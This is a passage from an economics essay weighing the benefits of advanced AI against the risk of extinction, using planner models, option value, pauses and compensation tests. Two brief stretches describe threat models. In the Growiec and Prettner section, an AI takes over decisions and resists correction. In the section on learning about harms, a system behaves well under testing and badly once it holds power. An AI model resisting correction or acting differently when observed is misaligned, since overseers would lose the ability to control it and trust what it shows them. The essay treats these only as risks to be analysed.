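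Large spending could still be justified, because the baseline assumes that money does very little to lower the risk. If 1% of a year's GDP, or $850 per person, lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, each person would gain $10,000 worth of safety. Large spending could also be justified if the risk were higher. With a 10% chance of extinction and the other assumptions unchanged, the first dollar would buy about $4 worth of safety. As Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

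### After an AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner should be far more cautious than Jones suggests. They argue that explosive growth would require AI to take over the most important decisions in business and government, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold up everything else. They expect that people would be unable to take back control.

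Extinction could then come about in two ways. The AI's goals could conflict with human welfare from the start, or they could be good at first and go wrong later, with the AI resisting correction. Growiec and Prettner calculate the overall risk as:

Chance of doom = a × t × m + a × t × (1 − m) × n

Here a is the chance that anyone builds an AI capable of doing all human work, and t is the chance that it then takes over. m is the chance that its goals are bad from the start, and n is the chance that good goals later go bad and can't be corrected. If all four are 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%.

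Their planner compares a takeover that raises growth to 30% a year with a world where people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the main case, where γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would allow the takeover only if humanity had at least 196 years left. The two thresholds are consistent because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after 196 years makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future.

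The planner would accept up to a 1.2% chance that an AI that starts with good goals causes extinction after 50 years, if the immediate risk is only 0.003%. In another scenario, the side effects of growth make extinction more likely as people get richer, and the AI does nothing to reduce that risk. If the risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never allow the takeover.

The 0.28% depends heavily on how well off people are assumed to be already. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. People would then already have 99.5% of the utility that consumption could ever provide, so AI could add almost nothing. The same assumption makes a year of life worth more than 400 times annual consumption, or about $17 million for an American, compared with $250,000 in Jones's calculation.

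If we use Jones's value for a year of life, six times annual consumption, and keep everything else the same, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The 16% is more believable because Jones's value comes from what people and governments actually pay to reduce risks. Growiec and Prettner's results for γ = 2, where the planner would refuse even a one-in-80,000 risk, imply a value of life much further from what people actually pay.

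Their results for logarithmic utility don't, because a year of life is then worth about 11 times annual consumption. In that case the planner would accept an immediate risk of up to 45%, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because when consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up seven-eighths of it sets people back by only about seven years.

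So, as in section 4, a gamble can be worth taking and still call for heavy spending on safety.

### Could AI reduce other risks?

The calculations so far assume that humanity would be safe from extinction without AI. But nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone anyway, and AI could help prevent them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress can make humanity safer in the long run even if it is dangerous for a while.

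Suppose the world faces a 0.1% annual risk of extinction during a century of development and is safe afterward. The total risk is about 10%. If development goes twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 5%. If development stops halfway, the risk stays at 0.1% a year and extinction is eventually almost certain.

Growth can also make people more willing to give up consumption for safety. When γ is above 1, extra consumption matters less and less as people get richer, while survival remains valuable to them. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner at first accepts rising danger in return for higher consumption, but later gives up increasing amounts of consumption to reduce the danger. The risk rises and then falls towards zero, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. If γ is 1 or less, the risk never falls fast enough, and extinction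 is eventually certain. A high γ therefore makes it harder to justify risking catastrophe to get richer through AI, though it also supports the argument that wealth brings safety.

In the paper's main example, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden leap ten years ahead in technology raises this chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. An AI that brought about the leap but carried a one-time risk of its own would make humanity safer only if that risk were below about 1.1%. Even an AI that immediately ended every other danger would improve the chance of survival only if its own risk were below 35%.

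Jones's calculation can also include AI's protection against other catastrophes, which works like a lower death rate. If AI removed a background risk of 0.1% a year, the highest acceptable risk from AI for γ = 2 and 10% growth would rise from 5% to nearly 10%.

How much this benefit is worth depends on how large the other risks are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, so nearly all the danger comes from human activity. According to Growiec and Prettner, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, with about 10 percentage points due to AI. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put it at 5%, with 3 points due to AI. If AI removed all the other risks, it would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe this century by about 7 percentage points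 on Ord's estimate and 2 on Metaculus's. Growiec and Prettner add that AI might instead make the other risks worse, for example by helping someone design a deadly pathogen.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also has conditions that AI may not meet:

- **Protection has to speed up along with danger.** If AI helps people design pathogens faster but vaccines take as long as before, faster progress is more dangerous. In one of the paper's own examples, technology speeds up while protective measures improve only at their old pace, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero.
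- **The danger has to come from having risky technologies, not from introducing them.** If each new and more capable AI system carries a fixed risk when developers first build it, building the same systems sooner doesn't change the total. If building several at once is more dangerous than building them one by one, going faster makes things worse.
- **Governments have to respond reasonably well.** The planner in the model gives up consumption for safety as soon as this is worthwhile. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy could reverse their result.

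The last condition is the most doubtful. In an online discussion of a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter said that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, no matter how rich they are. The races between AI developers described in section 4 have the same effect. A forum *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad also reports his objection that the early version of the model made danger depend on consumption, when technology is the more plausible cause. The 2024 version makes danger depend on technology, and its authors believe this answers his objection.

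In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if risky technology already exists, the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all progress, but a much weaker one for speeding up AI in particular, since AI could be slowed while work on vaccines and pandemic detection continued.

A delay can also make AI itself safer if developers use the time well. In one of Gan's plans, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and later develops the same systems at the original pace. Because computing power keeps growing in the meantime, development then takes a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. The 75% comes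 from the scenario in section 4, so these figures show what a delay could achieve if the danger were that large.

### What decides whether the sum is positive

Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates of the curvature parameter γ are above 1. But these estimates come from individual decisions, such as how much to save or work, and Growiec and Prettner warn that the same number may not describe how humanity should weigh the risk of extinction. A planner who uses a γ of 1 instead of 2 would accept about seven times as much risk for 10% growth.

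**Longer lives and later people.** If AI only makes people richer, a planner who cares more about future generations accepts less risk. When Jones lowers r from 2% to 0.55%, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% (for γ = 2), and it approaches zero as r does. But if AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 91%.

This figure depends on population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die the population grows half a percentage point faster every year, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives enormous weight to the extra people. If the number of births each year is fixed instead, he finds that a planner who doesn't discount the future at all would accept a risk of at most 50% in return for doubling everyone's lifespan. That is still a very large risk, so the case for accepting the risk from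 AI depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

**The chance of catastrophe.** Estimates of p differ even more than the risks planners would accept. Growiec and Prettner list guesses from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development). The gamble is worth taking in every case in Jones's table at LeCun's figure, but in almost none at Yudkowsky's.

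Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. These estimates cover AI as a whole, so they fit Jones's one-time gamble better than a decision about a single system, which would bring only part of the risk and benefit. For γ = 2, a 10% risk is too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if AI also doubles their lifespans and nobody could get the same benefit more safely.

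## What changes when one outcome cannot be reversed

Section 5 describes a planner who could accept a 10% risk of extinction if AI doubled people's lifespans and nobody could get the same benefit more safely. Waiting may be a safer way to get it. A developer that postpones a system can usually still build it later, but extinction is permanent. A project whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm can therefore still be the wrong one to start today.

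### Large losses and permanent losses

An outcome is irreversible, as the term is used here, if nothing done later could restore what it destroyed. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. The narrower definition is more useful for choosing between policies.

Whether a loss can be reversed is separate from how large it is. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, yet Europe's population eventually recovered. If a builder drains the only pond where a certain snail lives, the loss is small but permanent. Human extinction would be both enormous and permanent. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, expressed the difference between recoverable losses and extinction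 as a formula that multiplies each year's welfare by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A war or a depression lowers welfare for some years but leaves the survival term at 1, whereas extinction sets it to 0 for every later year.

Whether a loss is permanent can also depend on whose loss it is. Europe recovered from the plague, but the loss was permanent for the people who died of it, as it is for people who die while waiting for a new technology.

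### The value of being able to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wild valley when nobody knows how much later generations will value it. A government that preserves the valley can still allow building later, but one that allows building now can't restore the valley if people turn out to care about it a great deal. Preserving the valley therefore has an extra benefit, called option value, because it keeps the choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher's result holds even for a planner who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about the average outcome.

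The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose its benefit is B and a catastrophe would cost 8B. The risk is either zero or 20%, and the two are equally likely, so the average risk is 10%. A year of research would reveal which is true. Waiting makes the whole project worth 5% less, because its benefit and any loss both come later. The planner's choices are then worth:

Build now: B − 10% × 8B = 0.2B

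Wait and learn the risk: 50% × 0.95B = 0.475B

Wait and learn nothing: 0.95 × 0.2B = 0.19B

Waiting is worth more than twice as much as building now, because a planner who learns that the risk is 20% can cancel the project and avoid an expected loss of 1.6B. A planner who compared building now only with never building would go ahead.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares two common measures of this advantage. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" is what learning adds for someone who waits, here 0.475B − 0.19B = 0.285B. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's measure is the value of waiting minus the value of the best choice open to someone who must decide today, here 0.475B − 0.2B = 0.275B.

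Even if the research gave the right answer only 64% of the time, waiting would still be slightly better than building now. But if it taught the planner nothing, building now would be better (0.2B versus 0.19B). The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* also makes the point that delay gains nothing if more information can't resolve the uncertainty.

Learning is also worthless if it wouldn't change the decision. Suppose society could repair nine-tenths of the damage after a catastrophe, leaving a lasting loss of 0.8B. The system would then be worth building even at a 20% risk, so the planner should start immediately.

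A developer may have no reason to wait even when the loss is permanent. Suppose it captures 5% of B and would lose only this revenue in a catastrophe. If it learned that the risk was 20%, it would still build, at least if construction is cheap, because it would have an 80% chance of keeping the revenue. Waiting a year to learn the risk would cost it 5% of its expected revenue and gain it nothing. Nearly all of the option value of waiting goes to other people, so the developer ignores it.

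The example satisfies premise 5 of the cancellation argument, and it puts benefits and irreversible losses on one scale, as premise 3 requires. But the project has to be better than both waiting and having no project at all.

### When time alone reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning from one project to a whole economy. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous, in which case a disaster strikes at some unknown time. Every industry using it then suffers continuing damage, and some can't switch back. The more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage.

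In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance. It falls to about 8% after 20 such years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the industries where it could do the least damage. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt it too early.

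Faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%. An industry that can't switch back suffers damage that grows along with the technology. At Acemoglu and Lensman's discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at $1 a year and continues forever is worth about $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster improvement also makes the long-run benefits more valuable, but a short delay gives up only the next few years of benefits.

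The faster technology should still get its first users sooner, because it pulls ahead of the old one more quickly. In the model's solution for this example, adoption starts after about 9 years instead of 18, but then spreads more slowly.

If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, the conclusion reverses, and faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that an industry can avoid the damage by not adopting the technology. That may be true of a school system that doesn't use chatbots, but a farm that avoided AI would not escape an extinction caused by someone else's system. For the worst risks, the development of more capable systems needs to be gradual, because adopting existing ones slowly may protect nobody.

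### When only use reveals the danger

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few of them use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through use. (He is not the Gan whose models of AI races appear in section 4.)

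His model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, with a 35% chance that it also does harm worth 3. The expected value of using it for one period is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt it. But suppose full use for one period would certainly reveal any harm, and people could then stop. The planner should now adopt AI everywhere at once. The first period loses 0.05 on average, but there is a 65% chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second.

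If people can't stop once they have started, the best plan is to begin with about 46% of the possible uses and expand if no harm appears. This assumes that using AI in 46% of cases has a 46% chance of revealing a harm that exists, and that the second period counts for 5% less. An optimistic planner, who puts the chance of harm at 25%, would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but should begin with about 76% of uses if adoption is permanent. Learning by doing can therefore make a pessimist bolder and an optimist more careful. (These figures come from solving the model directly, because some formulas in the 2024 draft contain algebraic slips.)

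The two models suit different risks. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that resemble those from earlier computer technology, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, also includes disruption to education. A laboratory study might show that chatbots make it easier to cheat on essays, but not how schools will change their exams in response or how much students will gain from personal tutoring. People can respond to most of these harms after they appear, though doing so can be expensive.

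The risk that a model will help someone make biological weapons is better suited to study in the lab. Experts can test whether the model gives dangerous instructions before its developer releases it, and it would be absurd to wait for an attack to find out. The release may be permanent if the developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

Loss of control over an AI system is harder to classify. Developers can test for it, but a system might behave well in a test and badly once it has real power. Learning by doing is not a safe alternative. The planner in Gans's model sees the harm in the first period and responds in the second, which is impossible if the first clear sign of danger is extinction.

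Experience with weaker systems can help here. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for a general audience, proposes small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) similarly proposes that regulators choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, after which they would release or withdraw the system.

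In the earlier example, suppose a pilot carried a hundredth of the full system's risk and revealed whether the system was dangerous. The pilot would add 0.008B in expected losses and raise the project's value from 0.2B to about 0.47B. But a pilot helps only if the small system fails in the same ways as the large one.

### People who die during the delay

Delaying AI can also do permanent harm. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. If AI could have saved them, a delay deprives them of everything they stood to gain from it.

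Matthew Barnett, whose comment about positive externalities appeared in section 1, put the chance of doom at not much more than 10% in an April 2024 discussion below Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). At that level, he argued, rules that considerably delay AI are likely to cause the early deaths of people alive today, including one's own family and friends. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, asked whether he would accept a one-year pause, even if he rejected a ten-year one. Barnett was open to the idea but doubted that the benefits would be large enough.

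Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the time developers reach AGI would have roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. He thought it would improve the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points, enough to justify the pause even for the sake of an elderly relative with cancer. Barnett replied that hardly any policy could improve the odds that much if the whole risk was only about 10%. He suggested that a one-year pause would only have to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points, because about 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic. Kokotajlo agreed that this was the right threshold for people who mostly care about those alive now.

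They still disagreed about whether a pause would make AI that much safer. Barnett found it plausible but was sceptical of the explanations he had heard. If the risk is 10%, the pause would have to remove about a fourteenth of it, or 0.7 percentage points. Even that requirement may be too high, because it assumes that AI would have saved everyone who died during the year. If AI would have prevented only half of those deaths, the pause would have to remove 0.35 points.

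The case for haste almost disappears if future generations count equally. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even on cautious assumptions. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste at most 1% of the available time. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By this reckoning, a one-year pause needs to lower the risk by only about one in a billion to be worthwhile.

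Bostrom added in 2003 that people who care only about those who already exist, or will exist anyway, have to balance safety against speed. In his 2026 paper he works out that balance for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. A patient can wait for a safer operation, but might die first.

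In his simplest model of timing, people have 40 years left to live on average, and successful AI would give them 1,400. The risk from AI falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. People should wait roughly as long as the yearly fall in that risk is larger than their chance of dying that year. They should therefore launch early if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The longest waits come when the risk starts out high and progress is between these extremes.

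Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the average remaining lifespan of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are not old. If the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year (one percentage point in the first year), then launching immediately is optimal under Bostrom's formula at a death rate of 2.5%. At 0.75%, the optimal delay is almost five years, or slightly less after allowing for the ageing of people now alive.

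His more detailed models assume that safety research progresses fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system. In these models, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Kokotajlo also wanted a pause at that point, though both are guessing how fast safety research would progress.

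Bostrom adds safety tests, which dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. The best plan is then to launch soon if a system keeps passing and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. This is another case of option value, since the tests are useful only if the developer hasn't already committed to a launch date.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider the calculation's narrow view the whole truth about ethics, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for AI. He calculates in the paper that if people became confident that other treatments would soon slow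 ageing by 90%, they could wait 50 years for AI with less risk of dying than they now face in ten.

### When a pause becomes permanent

A delay preserves the choice to build only if it eventually ends. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential, so a permanent ban on advanced AI could qualify. Such a ban might even lead to extinction, as halting technology midway does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example (section 5).

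In the 2026 paper, he describes how a temporary pause could turn into such a ban. Governments might postpone AI each time the launch date arrives, as someone who shrinks from cold water may put off a swim every day. Leaders who are neither old nor ill could always find it prudent to wait a few more decades. He expects competition between countries to prevent this in most cases, but a strictly enforced international ban would leave no country where development could continue. A pause by one leading developer is much less likely to last, because it ends when a rival catches up.

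Enforcing a ban might also require a government with dangerous powers. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay preferred human extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state. Another, Wei Dai, who has arguably lived under totalitarianism, replied that AGI itself makes such a state more likely, and supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent it. Building AI and stopping it could therefore each lead to permanent tyranny, and it isn't obvious which makes it more likely.

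In the earlier example, waiting is worth 0.475B and building now 0.2B, so waiting is better unless the chance of a permanent ban is above about 58%. This treats a future without the system as worth zero, as in the original comparison. If stagnation would itself end in disaster, a smaller chance would be enough to favor building now. Still, each generation would have a new opportunity to repeal a ban.

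A more practical worry is that building AI may become riskier during the wait. Bostrom points out that a pause could move AI development to less careful companies and countries, or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving, so AI would leap ahead when the pause ended. If any of this raised the risk enough, waiting would no longer be the better choice, even though it kept open the option to build.

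### Who can still have the benefits

If a pause ends, people can still have most of the benefits AI would have brought earlier, including cheaper goods, scientific discoveries and cures for disease. This applies to everyone born later and to most people alive when the pause begins. More than 99% of people alive at the start would live through a one-year pause, and roughly 93% through a ten-year one. Those who would die during the pause are mainly old or ill, and Bostrom argues that such people, like those whose lives are now miserable, have the most reason to want an early launch. Extinction would deprive all of these groups of the benefits.

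The asymmetry is weaker for longer lives than for wealth. A society that gets rich ten years late is still rich, but someone who dies during those ten years can't get a longer life later or be compensated for missing it. In section 5, longer lives justified far more risk than wealth did, so the most valuable benefit of AI is also the one most reduced by delay.

Even so, the deaths don't make a short delay as harmful as the example assumed. It counted each year of waiting as a 5% loss, almost seven times the share of people who die in a year. Even at that rate, the planner could wait nearly 18 years to learn whether the system was dangerous and still do better than by building today. But if nobody learned anything in that time and the system became no safer, building at the start would have been better.

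## Whether gains can compensate people for a risk of extinction

Premise 3 of the cancellation argument puts the uncaptured benefits of AI and the losses from a catastrophe on one scale. Economists usually justify such sums by asking whether the people who gain from a change could compensate the people who lose. This is a problem for the premise, because nobody can compensate someone who died during a delay, or anyone at all after an extinction.

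### Could the winners pay the losers?

By the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor proposed and John Hicks supported in 1939, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In section 2, an AI service cost a translator $30 and brought the client and the developer $95 between them. They could have paid the translator $30 and kept $65, so the change passes, whether or not they pay. In *How to value a person's life* (2022), the philosopher John Broome complains that neither Kaldor nor Hicks gave any real argument for the test, and that some changes pass it even though they are obviously for the worse.

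Even hypothetical compensation would be impossible after an extinction, because no one would be left to pay or receive it, just as no court would be left to award damages.

The usual reply is to apply the test in advance, when everyone is alive and faces both a risk and a prospect of gain. In one version of the bet from section 1, the world could expect to gain about $2.3 trillion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. At $10 million per life, $10 would compensate each person for that risk. The expected gain is almost $290 per person, so the winners could pay everyone $10 beforehand and keep most of the money.

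### Broome's sealed box

Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argued that this reply takes advantage of people's ignorance. *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, which calls the problem the "Broome paradox", uses the example of a long tunnel. Suppose that building it will kill one of 10,000 people, and that each would accept a one-in-10,000 risk for $1,000. The death then appears to cost $10 million. But the person who is going to die accepts the $1,000 only because they don't know they will be the one, and would otherwise refuse any sum, because money is no use to the dead.

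In one of Broome's examples, a computer has put the names of the people a project will kill in a sealed box. The project can pass the test if the box stays closed, but it will fail if officials open it, because the victims will then refuse every offer of compensation. Officials who use this method can also end up favouring a project that will kill a thousand unknown people over one that will kill a single known person. And if people ignore risks as small as one in ten million, a country of 50 million could kill five of them at random and count no loss. People who ignored a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction would be ignoring 800 expected deaths.

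Broome concluded that the correct valuation is the one made after the event, when everyone knows who has died. But in his examples somebody is certain to die. If a project carries a 0.1% chance of extinction, then 999 times out of 1,000 everyone who accepted the risk survives to enjoy the gain, so a government that goes ahead isn't knowingly deceiving a victim. The compensation test still fails, because a 0.1% chance of a loss that no sum could compensate for has no finite price when valued after the event.

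The economist E. J. Mishan, whose method Broome was criticising, held that people are the best judges of their own interests, even when they know their information is incomplete. Broome answered that people who know only the odds can't know whether accepting the money is in their interest.

Other defenders see the ignorance as an advantage. Linnerooth reports in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?* (1982) that Milton Weinstein and colleagues argued that funding for a dialysis centre should be decided before anyone knows who will need it. Nobody can then favour themselves. This is a good answer when everyone has similar prospects, but with AI, people may share the risk of extinction equally and have very different chances of gaining.

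Michael Jones-Lee, an economist who debated Broome for a decade, gave the more political answer that a democratic government should respect people's considered attitudes to risk, even if this makes its decisions somewhat less consistent.

### Why small risks are a poor guide to large ones

Linnerooth accepted part of Broome's criticism. As people's risk of death rises, they become less likely to live to spend their compensation, so the amount they demand rises faster than the risk. She found that this effect hardly matters for small risks but makes compensation a misleading measure of large ones.

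The utility formula from section 5 can show how misleading. The average American's utility is 7 − 1 ÷ consumption, which is 6 at today's consumption of 1. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, a one-time risk is just acceptable when:

(1 − risk) × (7 − 1 ÷ new consumption) = 6

The last column of the table gives what the same person would sacrifice to escape the risk.

| Risk of death | Rise in consumption needed to accept it | Consumption given up to avoid it |
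|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 200% | 37.5% |
| 15% | No rise is enough | 47% |

Going from a 1% risk to a 10% risk multiplies the required compensation by about 31. Above one in seven, no amount of money is enough. (The limit in section 5 was 7.1% because people there would have become richer even without AI.)

For large risks, the result also depends on who must compensate whom. Suppose a project exposes a bystander to a 10% risk and brings other people a gain equal to the bystander's whole consumption. If the project hasn't started, the bystander would demand 200% of their consumption to accept the risk, which is more than the others gain, so starting it fails the test. If it is already running, the bystander can offer at most 37.5% to have it stopped, which is too little to compensate the others, so stopping it fails too. Tibor Scitovsky found a related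 contradiction in 1941, in which each of two situations counts as an improvement on the other.

Broome holds that the badness of a risk is proportional to its probability, so a 10% risk is ten times as bad as a 1% risk, not 31 times. A figure such as $10 million per life, measured on small risks, can therefore still give a rough idea of how much a large risk harms each person, but not of what people would accept in return for bearing it.

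### Eight million deaths, or a 0.1% chance of eight billion

Most evidence on the value of a statistical life comes from risks that people face separately, such as those of dangerous jobs. When a miner dies, the miner's family can inherit the extra wages. Jones-Lee objected that Broome had left out bequests, since people who care about their dependants still value money when they expect to die. The objection is fair in the tunnel case. But extinction would kill the heirs too, so Broome's assumption that nobody can leave a bequest, though artificial for ordinary deaths, would hold.

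A price based on dangerous jobs may therefore be too low for a risk that everyone shares. It's hard to be sure, because parents may also demand more for risking their lives if their children need them alive, as Linnerooth points out.

One hypothetical project will certainly kill 8 million people scattered around the world, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion. Each person faces a 0.1% risk in both cases, and expected deaths are the same. At $10 million per life, the expected loss from each project is $80 trillion.

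The 8 million deaths would be a terrible loss, about as many as now occur worldwide in 47 days. But relatives would survive to raise the victims' children, hospitals and governments would keep working, and later generations would be born. The second project will most likely kill nobody, but if it goes wrong, it will leave no survivors, institutions or later generations. The method assigns the two projects equal costs because it counts only what people would pay to protect themselves.

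In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh pointed out that future people can't bargain with us or pay us to protect them. Whether their absence would be a loss is a separate question. A future without them is worse on what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the total view, because it contains less wellbeing. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who are never born aren't harmed. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value at all. Even someone who disagrees with him may care whether anyone will read their books or look after their city, which could still happen after the scattered deaths but not after an extinction.

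Equality would instead favor extinction over the scattered deaths, because extinction treats everyone alike, while the scattered deaths take everything from one person in a thousand and leave the rest with the gains. Few people would consider that a reason to prefer extinction.

Cost-benefit analysis done in advance doesn't necessarily favour developers. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use it to argue for much more spending on safety. They combine published estimates of the danger from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

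Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of future generations, because they think giving it full weight would require sacrifices that voters would reject. They also admit that the estimates for AI are the most speculative of the three.

### People who gain little

The Kaldor-Hicks test ignores who gets the gains. Suppose an AI system carries a 1% risk of extinction, multiplies a shareholder's consumption by ten, and raises a farm worker's by 2%. If both start at the American average, each needs a 6.5% rise to make up for the risk, so the shareholder is far better off and the worker is worse off. The shareholder could compensate 200 such workers and still come out ahead, so the system passes the test even if 200 people lose for each one who gains and none of the losers is paid.

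Poverty makes the bias worse. By the same formula, an average American would want about $2,700 a year to accept a 1% risk, while someone who consumes half as much would want only about $540. Broome explains that people in poor countries ask for less because money is worth more to them, even though their lives are just as valuable. He proposes adjusting the sums for this. According to *Right numeraire or the just weights*, the main alternatives to plain addition all give more weight to people who are worse off.

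### Consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a bridge that is starting to open. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström contrasts the driver, who at least asks the passengers, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

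Nobody can opt out of an extinction caused by AI, and a person who gains almost nothing from AI is as exposed as its developers. People accept many other risks that nobody asked them about, such as being hit by a car. But even a pedestrian who has never owned a car benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and can avoid some dangerous roads. Governments can also count road deaths and lower the speed limit, and insurers can pay the victims' families. With vaccination, the person who risks side effects usually gets much of the protection and can often refuse.

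Häggström notes that if everyone had to agree, no project that affects many people could go ahead. He asks instead for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in August 2025 that none of these conditions had been met. Even an ideal American election would leave out about 95% of the people exposed to the risk.

Consenting to a risk once also doesn't mean consenting to it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2% chance that AI development causes extinction. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

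### What could still justify the risk

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can answer that stopping AI also affects people without their consent. Patients who die waiting for a cure that AI would have found never agreed to wait. In his 2% figure, Aaronson also allows for the possibility, discussed in section 5, that AI would prevent other catastrophes. If AI would prevent more deaths than it risks, a rule that forbids it for lack of consent could lead to more deaths.

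Broome doesn't think a project is wrong just because it will kill someone, since it might, for example, spare millions of people great suffering. A compensation test can show that a project is good if the payments are actually made, but failing the test doesn't show that a project is bad. He compares the test to measuring losses in roses. If no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, it wouldn't follow that a dry day is infinitely valuable.

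Consequentialists still have to decide whose gains count. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical commentary, warns that some utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of enormous numbers of happy AIs. It acknowledges that possibly none of them would endorse extinction, but it objects to letting a small group gamble with everyone's future, whatever the group's motives.

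Some writers think results are not the only thing that matters. Linnerooth considers taking a life morally different from failing to save one, so a developer that causes deaths may do something worse than a government that delays a cure. Broome thinks people sometimes ought not to do what brings the most good, because doing so would be too unfair.

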